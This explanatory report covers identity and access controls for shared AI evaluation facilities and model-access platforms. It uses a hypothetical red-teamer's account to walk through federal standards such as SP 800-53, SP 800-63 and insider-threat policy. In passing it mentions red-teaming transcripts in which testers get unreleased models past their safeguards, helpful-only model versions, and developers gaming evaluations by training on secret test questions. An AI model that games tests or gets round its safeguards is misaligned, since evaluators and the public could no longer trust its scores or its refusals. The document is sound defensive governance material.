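# Identity and access controls for shared AI evaluation environments and model-access platforms

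## Who uses a shared AI test environment, and what it must keep apart

Identity and access controls establish who is using a computer system and determine what each user may do. Governments developed much of the practice for their own information systems. AI developers now face a new form of this problem because outside testers check their most capable models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. These testers need real access to models that are valuable and possibly harmful.

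A developer that tests its own models on its own machines only has to meet its own requirements. Access control is harder when one facility holds models from several competing developers, or when one service opens them to many users. Competitors, outside testers and the host's technicians are then all legitimate users of the same system, and each has something that at least one of the others should not see.

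### Two kinds of shared system

A shared evaluation environment is a computing facility where people test models from more than one developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched one, called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), model providers submit models, data providers submit a dataset and a task, and NIST tests the models on them as a neutral host. Each dataset stays closed to everyone else so that developers cannot train their models on the test. The first three tasks, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, involve controlling tiny semiconductor devices, checking human genome variants and recognizing public emergencies in images.

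NIST says in its *FAQs* that it will protect submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret. This commitment has not yet been tested at AITE, because the environment opened with results from a single open-source example model and had no competitors to keep apart.

A model-access platform gives many users access to models from several developers through a single service. One example is USAi, which the General Services Administration, the agency that buys and runs shared services for the US government, opened to federal agencies in August 2025. Staff can use a chat page with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or connect their own software through what USAi advertises as "One API for many models". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A console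 shows agencies how their staff use the models. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* reported in October 2026 that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage.

Agencies use USAi to compare commercial models and choose a tool for office work. GSA called it an "evaluation suite" at its launch, so it is easy to confuse with a shared evaluation environment. Some testers in an evaluation environment need an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, which USAi users do not need.

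### The parties and the assets

Developers build the models and usually own them. Evaluators design and run the tests. Some are independent organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others are public bodies. The operator runs the shared machines, creates the accounts and keeps the records. An evaluator or a developer can be the operator, but in AITE a neutral host is. Some government staff test models at public institutes, and others are ordinary users of platforms such as USAi.

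Contractors complicate access decisions because the firm that pays them, the organisation that directs their work and the company whose model they use may all be different. Software agents complicate these decisions further. An agent is a program, often with an AI model choosing its actions, that carries out a series of steps with little supervision. In an evaluation environment, an agent can hold an account and also be the system under test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, for example, puts models inside software that gives them tools and then observes what they can do.

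What these parties have to protect differs in kind as well as in value.

| Asset | Who normally holds it | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Developer | A thief could run or alter the model without the developer's safeguards |
| An unreleased model and the details of its design | Developer | Competitors could learn its abilities and copy its methods |
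| A "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests | Developer, which may open it to an evaluator | A user could get dangerous help that the public version would refuse |
| Held-out tests, meaning secret questions and scoring methods | Evaluator | A developer could train on them and make the scores meaningless |
| Results, including transcripts and successful attacks | Evaluator and developer | Attackers could learn which safeguards fail and how |

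Some test results can be shared more widely than others. NIST publishes AITE scores with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, but a transcript in which a tester has persuaded an unreleased model to bypass its safeguards needs tighter access controls. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that evaluators' work might also produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received, which then need protection of their own.

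### One red-teamer, five organisations

In a hypothetical case, operator P hosts models from two competing developers, A and B. Evaluator E has agreed with A to test A's unreleased model. A red-teamer, a specialist who attacks a model to find out what its safeguards miss, will do part of this work for E over three weeks. Her employer is contractor V.

No single organisation has all the information needed to decide on her access. V knows whether she still works there, E knows what her task is, and A decides how much of the model E's people may see. P controls the machines but has to get most of these facts from the others. B is not part of the arrangement, but it relies on P to ensure that a login meant for A's model does not give access to anything of B's.

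The AI Security Institute tests unreleased models from several companies, so it has had to keep their information apart within one organisation. In a post published before it was renamed in February 2025, it describes splitting its staff into groups with different access, each with a list of named members who see only what they need to know. It also gives a code name to each main AI company and to each round of pre-release testing, so that a stray message reveals less to anyone outside the testing team. These measures are sensible, but the institute does not report how well they have worked.

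Sharing also lets a mistake spread. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how a fault in one contractor's test scenario affected several of its customers in 2026.

### The mutual-privacy problem

P should separate A and B completely and check that the separation holds, since neither needs anything from the other for the test to go ahead. Completely separating A and E would stop the test, because each needs something that the other would rather hide.

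Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, named this difficulty and defined it using sets. Each side has a set of things it wants to keep from the other and a set of things it requires from the other. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something the other wants to keep private. A mutual-privacy problem exists when this happens in both directions. The sets can include assurances as well as facts and files.

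E wants to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, since A could otherwise submit a cautious version and release a different one. E may also want the helpful-only version, access to the model's internal workings, and information about the training data. A has commercial and security reasons to withhold most of these.

A needs assurance that E's people are staying within the agreed limits and guarding what they learn. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch them work, but this would also let A see E's test questions, which it has no particular need to read.

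E has good reason to object. Once test questions enter a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory and is weak evidence of ability. Knowledge of the scoring method alone can distort a result. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised the conditions of the official emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour to suit. Some tests are also dangerous, because a good test of cyberattack or weapons chemistry contains knowledge that an attacker could use. Scale AI developed a chemistry test with a US government centre and kept the questions away from the models so that they would not enter training data, as one of its executives explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

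The usual arrangement favours the developer, because E reaches the model through an API on A's own servers, where A could record every question. A may promise not to, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, responded by keeping one set of questions that they expose to commercial APIs and another that they do not. The AI Security Institute says evaluators need guarantees against logging.

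Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who keep their tests secret from the developer lose some of its help. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could have helped the evaluator now known as METR find more troubling behaviour in its model had it known more about the planned audit. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the developer should instead give evaluators deeper access and more information, so that the tests can stay private. This seems right where the purpose is independence, though evaluators will spend some time rediscovering what the developer could have told them.

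A and E can rely on a trusted intermediary, in this example P, that sees both sides and tells each only what it is entitled to know. This needs no new technology, but A and E must both trust P instead of each other, and P's administrators may be able to read both A's model files and E's questions. Much therefore depends on how P controls its own staff. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers would have to give up some control and that someone would have to make sure the intermediary stays neutral. Hardware might one day reduce the need for trust by running the test in a sealed area of a chip that neither side can inspect. The demonstration Bucknall and colleagues cite could only run standard benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

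### The basic controls

Identification is the step in which a user claims an identity. The red-teamer enters the account name V-417, which belongs to her alone. If V's whole team shared one account, P could not tell which member had done what.

Authentication checks that the person claiming an identity is its rightful holder. She touches a physical security key that P has registered to V-417, so a thief who has only her password cannot log in. Authorisation then decides whether the user may take a particular action. P's system lets her send prompts to A's model but does not let her open B's. That decision may depend only on her job, or also on facts such as the date and the project. US federal guidance has described the second approach since 2014.

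Least privilege means giving users only the access their current task needs. Our red-teamer can question one model, but she cannot download it or browse E's other projects. The principle also limits how long access lasts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, one of the safeguards they draw from other industries. Without automatic expiry, V-417 may still work in the fourth week. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this access persistence and count it among the main security risks of outside testing.

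An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with its requests in place of a human login. The red-teamer's test script uses one to query A's model overnight. Anyone who copies the key can do the same, because P's system checks the key but not who is using it. Other digital credentials have the same weakness. Hurel and colleagues cite a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to extract large volumes of data.

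In federation, one organisation accepts another's signed statement about who a user is. The red-teamer signs in at V, V's system confirms to P that she is a current employee, and P never handles her password. If V dismisses her and closes her account, she can no longer start a new session at P. The drawback is that P relies on V to close accounts promptly.

Audit logging means keeping a record of who did what and when. An entry might show that V-417 downloaded a transcript from A's model at 14:05. A could use such records to check that E's people kept to the agreement without watching them work. But a log that includes the full text of each prompt also contains E's secret questions, which brings back the mutual-privacy problem. P has to decide what the log records and, separately, who may read it.

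### Three levels of evaluator access

"Access" to a model can range from typing questions into a chat box to inspecting the model's internal calculations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels describe the combination of model access, information about the model and working time that an evaluator receives, and they are not a legal standard.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
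|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers; the model's written reasoning; versions from different stages of training; helpful-only versions; the option to turn safety filters off | Standing instructions to the model; outline of training topics; safeguards and their performance; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model selects words; the probability of each word; the filters' responses | AL1, plus tool connections, settings in use and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
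| AL3, "white-box" | AL2, plus full access to internal calculations and training signals; further training towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters | AL2, plus detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and the developer's access rules for its own employees | More than 20 business days |

AL1, the lowest level, exposes what the model does. Even this "black-box" access can be risky, because the user may have a version that will help with a cyberattack on request. AL2 also exposes some of how the developer built the model, because a skilled tester can infer features of its architecture from word probabilities. AL3 exposes the model's internal workings, which could help a determined user reconstruct parts of it.

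The access-level labels do not yet have fixed meanings. Charnock and colleagues do not include a copy of the weights in what an AL3 evaluator receives, and they point out that an API can offer deep access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues, restating the scale four months later, include full access to the weights at AL3 and move the model's unedited reasoning from AL1 to AL2. If an agreement grants "AL3" without further detail, A and E could disagree about whether E may hold a copy of the weights.

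A developer also doesn't have to choose the same level in every column. For example, A might give the red-teamer the model access of AL2, even though her three weeks are only 15 business days, fewer than the 20 that go with AL1. A level applies to an evaluation as a whole, so P still has to turn it into permissions for V-417 on one model, with an end date.

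## Unique and proven identities in government systems, 2002 to 2025

Before P gives V-417 any permissions, it needs to know that the account belongs to one real person and that nobody else can use it. US federal agencies have had a general legal duty to protect their systems since 2002, when Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA). Congress updated the law in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, also called FISMA, which kept that basic duty. A private operator such as P usually doesn't have to follow the rules based on FISMA, but it can copy them, and they cover most of what can go wrong with an account.

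### From the law to a working system

FISMA makes each agency head responsible for security proportionate to the harm a breach could cause. NIST provides most of the technical detail through standards that turn this duty into a sequence of steps.

The agency first rates how much harm would result if the system's information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. Under FIPS 199, a Federal Information Processing Standard from 2004, it rates each of these harms as low, moderate or high. FIPS 200, from 2006, gives the whole system the highest rating that any of the three received. If P were a federal agency, it might rate a leak of A's unreleased model as high and an outage as low, because a test can wait a day, and its system would count as high-impact.

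Each rating has a baseline, a starting set of controls from SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security controls. The agency tailors the baseline by removing controls that do not apply, adding others and setting the details. The Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Identification and Authentication (IA) Standard* (2023) labels each control with the ratings that require it and adds "overlays" where the department wants more than the baseline. After assessors check the controls, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and grant the system an authority to operate. The agency keeps monitoring the system because its users and the threats to it change.

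SP 800-53 groups its controls into families with two-letter codes, such as IA for identification and authentication and AC for access control. Most controls have optional enhancements, numbered in brackets. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, reprints the IA family in *Identification and Authentication (IA)*, which lists 59 controls and enhancements. The AC family has 131. The current release of SP 800-53, 5.2.0, dates from August 2025, and FedRAMP describes it as a minor update.

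Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the operator to fill in. One requires the operator to disable expired accounts within a period it chooses, which could be an hour or a month. A claim to comply with SP 800-53 therefore means little until the operator also discloses what it wrote in the blanks.

### Whom the rules bind

The duty in the U.S. Code's section on *Federal agency responsibilities* covers systems that an agency uses or operates, and those that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on its behalf. It covers NIST's evaluation environment, and would cover P's facility if an agency hired P to run it.

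A private laboratory that tests its own model on its own servers for its own purposes normally falls outside FISMA, as does P if it works only for A, B and E. They can still agree by contract to follow parts of SP 800-53, but those parts then bind them through the contract rather than through FISMA. A company that sells a cloud service to federal agencies is also subject to FedRAMP's requirements. National security systems, such as those for intelligence work, have separate rules.

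The documents also differ in how binding they are. Agencies cannot waive a mandatory FIPS. NIST's guidelines use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but a company outside government does not have to follow either unless it has agreed to.

### The identity controls

IA-2 requires an organisation to identify and authenticate each of its own users uniquely, and to link that identity to any program running on the user's behalf. P would therefore have to link both the red-teamer's logins and her overnight test script to V-417. The enhancements add multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical key.

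IA-8 imposes the same basic duty for users from outside the organisation. NIST's commentary, included in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-2 Mappings*, lets an organisation treat contractors and guest researchers as its own users, so P could put the red-teamer in either group. If P treats her as an outsider, it may accept a credential issued elsewhere, but only if the credential meets NIST's rules, and P must keep a list of the external credentials it accepts.

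IA-4 governs identifiers. Someone with authority must approve V-417 before P assigns it, and P must not give the same identifier to another person for a set period, because an old log entry could then point to the wrong tester. FedRAMP also requires services in its more demanding classes to mark which users are contractors and which are foreign nationals.

IA-5 governs authenticators, meaning the passwords, keys and cards that prove an identity. P must check the identity of anyone who receives one, replace default passwords and have a procedure for lost keys. An enhancement forbids developers to leave unencrypted passwords or keys in software, so pasting an API key into a test script would break the rule.

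IA-12 covers identity proofing, the check that a claimed identity is real and belongs to the applicant. The operator collects evidence such as a passport, confirms that it is genuine and matches it to the person. Authentication alone cannot do this, because a security key shows only that the same person has come back, and that person could have registered it under a false name.

AC-2 covers accounts from creation to removal. According to FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, managers must approve new accounts, review existing ones and be told within a set period when a user leaves or no longer needs access. Two enhancements require the system to remove or disable temporary accounts automatically and to disable inactive ones. FedRAMP applies both in Classes C and D but not in the less demanding Class B, so a service can meet a federal baseline without expiring accounts automatically.

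### What a shared login destroys

Suppose four of V's testers share an account called V-TEAM, and at 02:10 someone uses it to download 200 transcripts from A's model. P can tell A which account was used, but not which tester was responsible or whether an outsider had stolen the password. The innocent testers cannot clear themselves either.

Sharing an account causes problems even before anything goes wrong. V-TEAM must have every permission that any of the four testers needs, so each tester has more access than her own task requires. P also has trouble noticing odd behaviour, because one record mixes four people's activity. When one tester leaves, she can still log in until P changes the password for the other three.

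SP 800-53 allows shared accounts. Under AC-2, operators must change a shared password when someone leaves the group, and an enhancement limits shared accounts to conditions that the operator defines. An enhancement to IA-2 requires each person to log in individually before entering a shared account, so actions can be traced to a person, provided the log records both steps. This is a reasonable compromise for old equipment that supports only one administrator account, but a modern evaluation service has little reason to need it.

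### The federal identity card

In August 2004, President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12 (HSPD-12), which ordered a common form of identification for federal employees and contractors. Until then, agencies had been issuing their own. NIST published the first version of the resulting standard, FIPS 201, six months later, according to the Secure Technology Alliance's *Government Identity/Credentialing Resources*.

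The current version is FIPS 201-3, from January 2022. It specifies the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, a smart card used to open doors and log in to computers. NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* sets out the directive's four requirements: sound identity checks, strong resistance to fraud, rapid electronic authentication, and accredited issuers. Before issuing a card, an agency also checks the applicant's background to assess trustworthiness, separately from verifying identity.

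Adoption took time, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still listed strong authentication under HSPD-12 as a priority about nine years after the directive.

The card would be useful to P mainly if P were a federal facility and the red-teamer worked there as a contractor. A private P cannot issue her one. NIST warns that following the standard does not ensure a particular system is secure, since much depends on how an agency builds and manages the rest of it.

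### Phishing-resistant login

In January 2022, OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (memorandum M-22-09) gave civilian agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024 to meet a set of security goals. The strategy was part of a move to "zero trust", in which a user is not trusted simply for being inside an agency's network. Its main identity requirement was phishing-resistant login for staff, contractors and partners.

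Ordinary multi-factor login can fail against a convincing fake website. The victim types a password and a six-digit code, and the attacker enters both on the real site within seconds. A security key stops this because it signs a response tied to the address the browser is visiting, so a response made for the fake address does not work at the real one.

OMB told agencies to stop accepting text messages, phone calls, one-time codes and push notifications for routine staff access. Agencies may use PIV cards or security keys that follow the open Web Authentication standard. OMB also ended requirements for special characters and regular password changes, which had led people to choose weaker passwords. Agencies also need to handle lost keys carefully, because an attacker who cannot defeat the login may try to persuade the help desk to reset it. OMB suggests making recovery deliberately difficult,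 for instance by requiring a live video check.

The policy remains in force. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) listed it in August 2026 among the policies that agencies should follow. That order, which Vought issued as OMB's director, extends one government login across public websites but does not cover systems built for agency staff and contractors.

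Agencies have been slower to plan for the policy than OMB intended. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies and found that 17 had not fully addressed the guidance as of August 2026. GAO told agencies including the departments of Agriculture, Education and Energy to finish identifying the people and programs active on their systems. An agency that cannot list its users will struggle to show that each has a unique identity. GAO assessed only plans, so its findings do not show how many staff still log in with codes.

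### Three scales for digital identity

NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63, explain how strong identity proofing and login should be. NIST (2025) published Revision 4 in July 2025 after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments. The revision adds defences against deepfakes in remote identity checks and rules for passkeys synced across a user's devices.

The guidelines set three separate assurance levels. The identity assurance level describes how well someone has proved who she is, and the authenticator assurance level describes the strength of her login. The federation assurance level applies only to logins that use federation. Unlike these levels, AL1 to AL3 describe how much of a model she can reach.

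| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity assurance level | One piece of evidence, which the applicant can present remotely | Stronger evidence, such as a passport with a chip; remote checks still possible | An attended check on site, with a biometric sample such as a fingerprint |
| Authenticator assurance level | One factor is enough | Two factors, with a phishing-resistant option on offer | Phishing-resistant login with a key that nobody can copy off its device |
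| Federation assurance level | A signed statement from the user's home organisation | A statement valid at one named service, with protection against an attacker who inserts a stolen one | The user also proves directly to the service that she holds a particular key |

To choose levels, an operator describes its service and divides the users into groups. For each group, it estimates how much harm an impostor could do with that group's permissions. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, this estimate determines a single starting level for all three scales. The operator then adjusts the level on each scale for privacy, ease of use and current threats, and documents its reasons. It continues to check how well the chosen levels work.

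P's administrators may be able to read A's model files and E's secret questions, so they need level 3 throughout, even if every visiting tester needs a lower level.

FedRAMP leaves less room to vary the scales, since it asks a cloud service to meet the same numbered level on all three. That level depends on the service's class. Notes of a discussion with NIST, published by the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, record complaints about this and the reply that NIST had split the guidelines into volumes so that the scales could stay separate. The complaints are fair, because stronger login may require only a small device, while stronger proofing may require a tester to travel.

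### Choosing levels for the red-teamer

At AL1, the red-teamer can send prompts to A's unreleased model and read its answers. An impostor in her account would see proprietary material but could not copy the model or inspect its internals. P rates the harm as moderate and starts at level 2 on each scale.

Level 2 suits proofing because NIST recommends it where users can see proprietary information, and she can complete it by video without travelling. Level 2 also suits federation because V's statement about her will work only at P, so an attacker could not reuse it at another facility.

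P should raise her authenticator assurance level to 3. AL1 can include a helpful-only version with its safety filters off, and someone who hijacked her account could use it to plan a cyberattack. She already carries a physical key, so if it meets the standard, the extra protection adds almost no burden for her. If A gives her only a version with its normal safeguards, level 2 with a phishing-resistant key would be enough.

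At AL3, she can see the model's internal calculations, detailed training data and the thresholds of A's safety filters. NIST reserves identity assurance level 3 for access such as direct use of several highly sensitive records. P should check her identity on site, because an impostor might learn information that A could never make secret again. The sensitivity of what she can see also justifies authenticator assurance level 3.

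Federation assurance level 3 addresses a different danger, the takeover of V's identity system. An attacker who controlled that system could issue a valid signed statement in the red-teamer's name. P would let the attacker in at level 2, but level 3 also requires the key that P has registered to V-417, which the attacker does not have.

These choices depend on the details of the agreement. If "AL3" includes a copy of the weights, as in Hurel and colleagues' version of the scale, no login can protect that copy once it leaves P's control.

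### From enrolment to expiry

The red-teamer's AL1 work begins on a Monday and ends on the Friday of the third week. Her account should pass through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Request | E names the task, the model and the end date; A agrees, and P's account manager approves | AC-2 |
| Proofing | V checks her passport and compares her face with the photograph by video; P accepts the result | IA-12 |
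| Identifier | P assigns V-417 to her alone and records that she is a contractor | IA-4 |
| Credential | P confirms that she is the person V checked, then registers her key and a spare | IA-5 |
| Use | P looks for unusual activity and requires fresh approval for more access or more time | AC-2 |
| Expiry | On the third Friday the system disables the account and ends its sessions and API keys | AC-2, IA-13 |

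NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* recommend encouraging users to register at least two separate means of login, so that an applicant who loses one key can use a spare and avoid a hurried recovery. They also require a notice to the applicant's confirmed address after identity proofing, which can alert her if someone else has enrolled in her name.

P should disable V-417 at the end but keep its history, so that if A finds a suspicious download two months later, P can still connect it to her.

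Closing an account does not always end the access it created. For example, a test script may still hold an access token, a temporary digital pass that programs accept in place of a login. Under an enhancement to IA-13, the control that covers identity providers, operators limit how long these tokens last, restrict where they work and revoke them. None of FedRAMP's baselines include this enhancement, so P would have to choose to adopt it.

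### When V holds the employment record

Suppose V dismisses the red-teamer at noon on the second Tuesday. P doesn't employ her and has no reason to notice. If V forgets to close her account, V's system will keep confirming that she is a current employee, so she can sign in at P until the third Friday, ten days later.

Even if V closes her account within a minute, a session already open at P may continue, because P checked with V only when the session began. The API key in her overnight script may also keep working if P issued it and never checks with V again.

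V can also mislead P with a true answer. If V moves E to another client's project, V's system will still confirm that she is a current employee. Only E or her manager knows that she no longer has any reason to use A's model. P needs separate confirmations that she still works for V and that she still has the task.

OMB's remedy within an agency is a central identity system that draws on personnel and contract records, so one change can promptly close the accounts of someone who leaves. AC-2 likewise calls for organisations to align account management with dismissals and transfers. P cannot do this alone because the records belong to V and E.

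The contract with V should therefore set a deadline for reporting departures, preferably in hours, and V's system should send the notice automatically. P can also end each session after a few hours and make API keys work only while V-417 is active. If P checks her status with V every day, she keeps access for at most a day after V records her dismissal.

This still depends on V's records being right, so even with a good partner P needs automatic expiry, which doesn't rely on those records. Expiry limits the harm from a missed notice to the days left in the project. P must also make sure that a disabled account stays disabled. Some systems create an account whenever a trusted partner vouches for someone, which could let her back in the following Monday under a new number.

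### Who might be shut out

Strict identity proofing could exclude some of the independent evaluators who make an outside test worthwhile. A two-person research group may have no identity system for P to trust. A foreign expert may have no US records, and a hacker known only by a pseudonym may refuse to give a legal name. Vought acknowledges part of this problem in his order on public websites, noting that people living abroad may have limited official records and may need another way to prove their identity.

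Foreign evaluators can prove their identity at NIST's identity assurance level 2 without a US address or credit history. NIST accepts a single piece of its strongest evidence at this level, and a passport with a chip can qualify. The checker can confirm the passport's digital signature using the issuing country's public key, then compare the holder's face with the photograph over live video. Level 3 is much harder because an evaluator may have to travel to another country for an appointment.

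Federation helps people whose employer already has a good identity system. V can check the red-teamer once, and P and other facilities can then rely on the result. The small group benefits only if it joins a larger organisation's system or pays a commercial identity provider. If developers want small evaluators to take part, they or P should cover that cost. Grading the checks by level of access also helps, because a volunteer who tests a model with its normal safeguards should not need the same checks as someone reading its training data.

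A pseudonymous tester can hide her name from P and A, but V knows it. P knows that V has checked the name, and A sees only V-417. SP 800-53 includes an option for pairwise pseudonyms, under which V identifies her to P by one code and to another facility by a different one. As a result, the two facilities cannot easily tell that they are dealing with the same person, so one may admit a tester whom the other has expelled. FedRAMP's baselines don't require pairwise pseudonyms. In the more demanding classes, they do require labels that could identify the only foreign contractor on a small team.

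Someone who will not tell any trusted organisation who she is can still test the public version of a model, but P should not give her an unreleased one. If she leaked it, P could close her account, but she could apply again under another name and nobody would know.

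## Insiders and contractors after the 2010 leaks

Identity checks offer little protection against insiders who misuse their own accounts. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had a valid account when she copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them in 2010. The US government responded with rules about insiders that apply across its agencies. Later prosecutions and studies have dealt with the same problem at AI companies.

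### From the leaks to the 2012 standards

Manning could access so much material partly because agencies had deliberately widened access. After the 9/11 attacks exposed gaps in how agencies shared information, the agencies spent the next decade closing those gaps, according to the White House's *U.S. Government Mitigation Efforts in Light of the Recent Unlawful Disclosure* (2010). An analyst in Iraq could therefore read cables from embassies around the world and copy them onto a disc.

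In November 2010, OMB told agencies to review how they protected classified information. KUNC's *After WikiLeaks disclosures, agencies told to review handling of secrets* (2010) quotes the instructions, which included checking that users had no broader access than their jobs required and restricting removable media such as discs and memory sticks.

President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* in October 2011. It requires the head of each agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, assess the agency's compliance every year and cooperate with outside assessors. The order also created a task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write binding minimum standards. FAS's *WikiLeaks Prompts Stronger Safeguards for Classified Info* pointed out that the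 order set up a structure for making security policy but did not define the policy itself.

Obama (2012) issued the standards in *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* about six weeks after that deadline. The *National Insider Threat Policy* gave agencies 180 days to establish their programmes. It defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to government resources, and it counts contractors and all their subcontractors as employees.

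The standards require agencies to be able to monitor what users do on every classified network. Agencies must also bring together personnel files, security records and computer logs for trained staff to analyse. A large download may mean little by itself, but it is more suspicious if the user has just resigned. Employees with clearances receive training within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. They sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks, classified or not, and use the results against them.

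Agencies must restrict who can see the monitoring results and must consult their lawyers and civil liberties officials. The 2011 order also prohibits its programmes from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) identifies 26 minimum standards and draws on assessments of more than 97 agencies. Agencies can phase in the standards. Under the Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021), monitoring one classified network is acceptable at an early stage, but a fully working programme is expected to monitor all classified networks.

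None of this binds P when it works only for private companies. Even at a federal facility, the standards are mandatory only for classified information, though the 2024 guide notes that agencies can use the same practices to protect sensitive unclassified material. NIST promises to protect models in its AITE as controlled unclassified information, so the AITE is an obvious place to apply these practices.

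### Three ways to lose the same files

The national policy covers insiders who cause harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Suppose 200 transcripts from A's model leave P's system through account V-417. The red-teamer may be selling them to a competitor, or she may have put them in an online folder to work from home and forgotten to restrict access. A thief may also have taken over her session. P's log could look much the same in all three cases.

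Each case needs a different defence. Screening might identify a malicious tester, but it doesn't stop a thief from using an honest tester's account. A physical security key hinders the thief but not the malicious tester. The careless tester needs training or, better still, a system that prevents her from moving the files. P should also make it safe for her to report a mistake, because treating every error as a crime gives her a reason to hide the open folder.

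Hurel and colleagues describe a real case in which a contractor to Anthropic left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in refining Anthropic's models. They list the case under access persistence, but it fits carelessness better because the problem was an open folder rather than a permission that had outlived a project. There is no evidence that anyone misused the folder.

### The controls and the failures they address

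*Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) specifies controls against insiders for national security systems. For other federal systems, the main ones are in SP 800-53.

PS-3 requires the operator to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them under conditions the operator chooses. This is meant to catch warning signs already on a person's record. Classified work also requires a clearance. But screening covers only a person's past, and Manning held a clearance. V will probably screen the red-teamer, so P should ask what V checked and when.

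PS-4 is the exit procedure. When someone leaves, the operator disables her access within a set period, cancels her credentials, collects her keys and equipment, and reminds her of any continuing duty of secrecy. PS-4 complements automatic expiry, which works only when the end date is known in advance.

PS-7, the external personnel security control in NIST SP 800-53, covers people who work for another firm. The platform operator must write down the security rules for the outside firm's staff and set a deadline for that firm to report transfers and departures, so that the operator finds out when someone is dismissed.

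AC-5, separation of duties, addresses a different danger, that one person could both steal the weights and hide the theft. An administrator who can create an account, give it access to A's weights and delete the log can do this alone. P should divide these tasks among different people. That is hard for an operator with three technical staff, and it fails if the people collude.

Two-person approval requires two authorised people to agree before the system carries out an action. SP 800-53 calls this dual authorization and makes it an optional enhancement to AC-3, the control on enforcing permissions. None of NIST's three baselines include it, but P should still adopt it for copying weights out of the environment or turning off logging. If P required it for routine work, the second person would soon approve everything without checking.

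PM-12 calls for an insider-threat programme. According to the copy of its guidance on STIG Viewer, a website that reprints government security controls, the programme has a senior official in charge and analyses technical and non-technical information centrally. This addresses the problem of different people each holding only some of the relevant information. For example, V may know that the red-teamer is in a pay dispute, E may know that she has stopped attending meetings, and P may know that she is downloading transcripts at night. P could start with one named contact at each organisation and a rule about what the contacts share.

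The AU family covers which events the system records, what each log entry contains, how long the operator keeps it and who reviews it. AU-6 requires regular review, since an unread log can help only after a loss. AU-9 protects the log from tampering. Its enhancements let P keep a copy on a separate system and stop most administrators from managing the log.

### How the duties reach contractors

Executive Order 13587 gives duties to agencies, which must pass them on to private firms. For classified work, the National Insider Threat Task Force describes a three-way relationship among the agency, its contractor, and one of four bodies, such as the Department of Defense, that set industrial security rules. Those rules require contractors with clearances to run their own insider-threat programmes.

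Contractors that hold controlled unclassified information follow SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for protecting it on non-federal systems. The 110 requirements in Revision 2, from 2020, include screening, separation of duties, log review and training staff to recognise signs of an insider threat, but not a full programme like the one PM-12 describes. SP 800-171 binds a private firm only through a contract or other agreement. Pentagon contracts that involve such information have required it since the end of 2017, along with a report within 72 hours of a cyber incident.

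For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks at three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and the firm checks its own compliance every year. Level 2 has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, which either the firm or an accredited outside assessor checks every three years, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check.

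The Pentagon began writing CMMC into new contracts on 10 November 2025, at first relying mainly on self-assessment. Under its timetable, outside assessment for Level 2 becomes a general contract condition from 10 November 2026, Level 3 follows a year later, and the scheme applies in full from November 2028. NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the CMMC rule still uses Revision 2.

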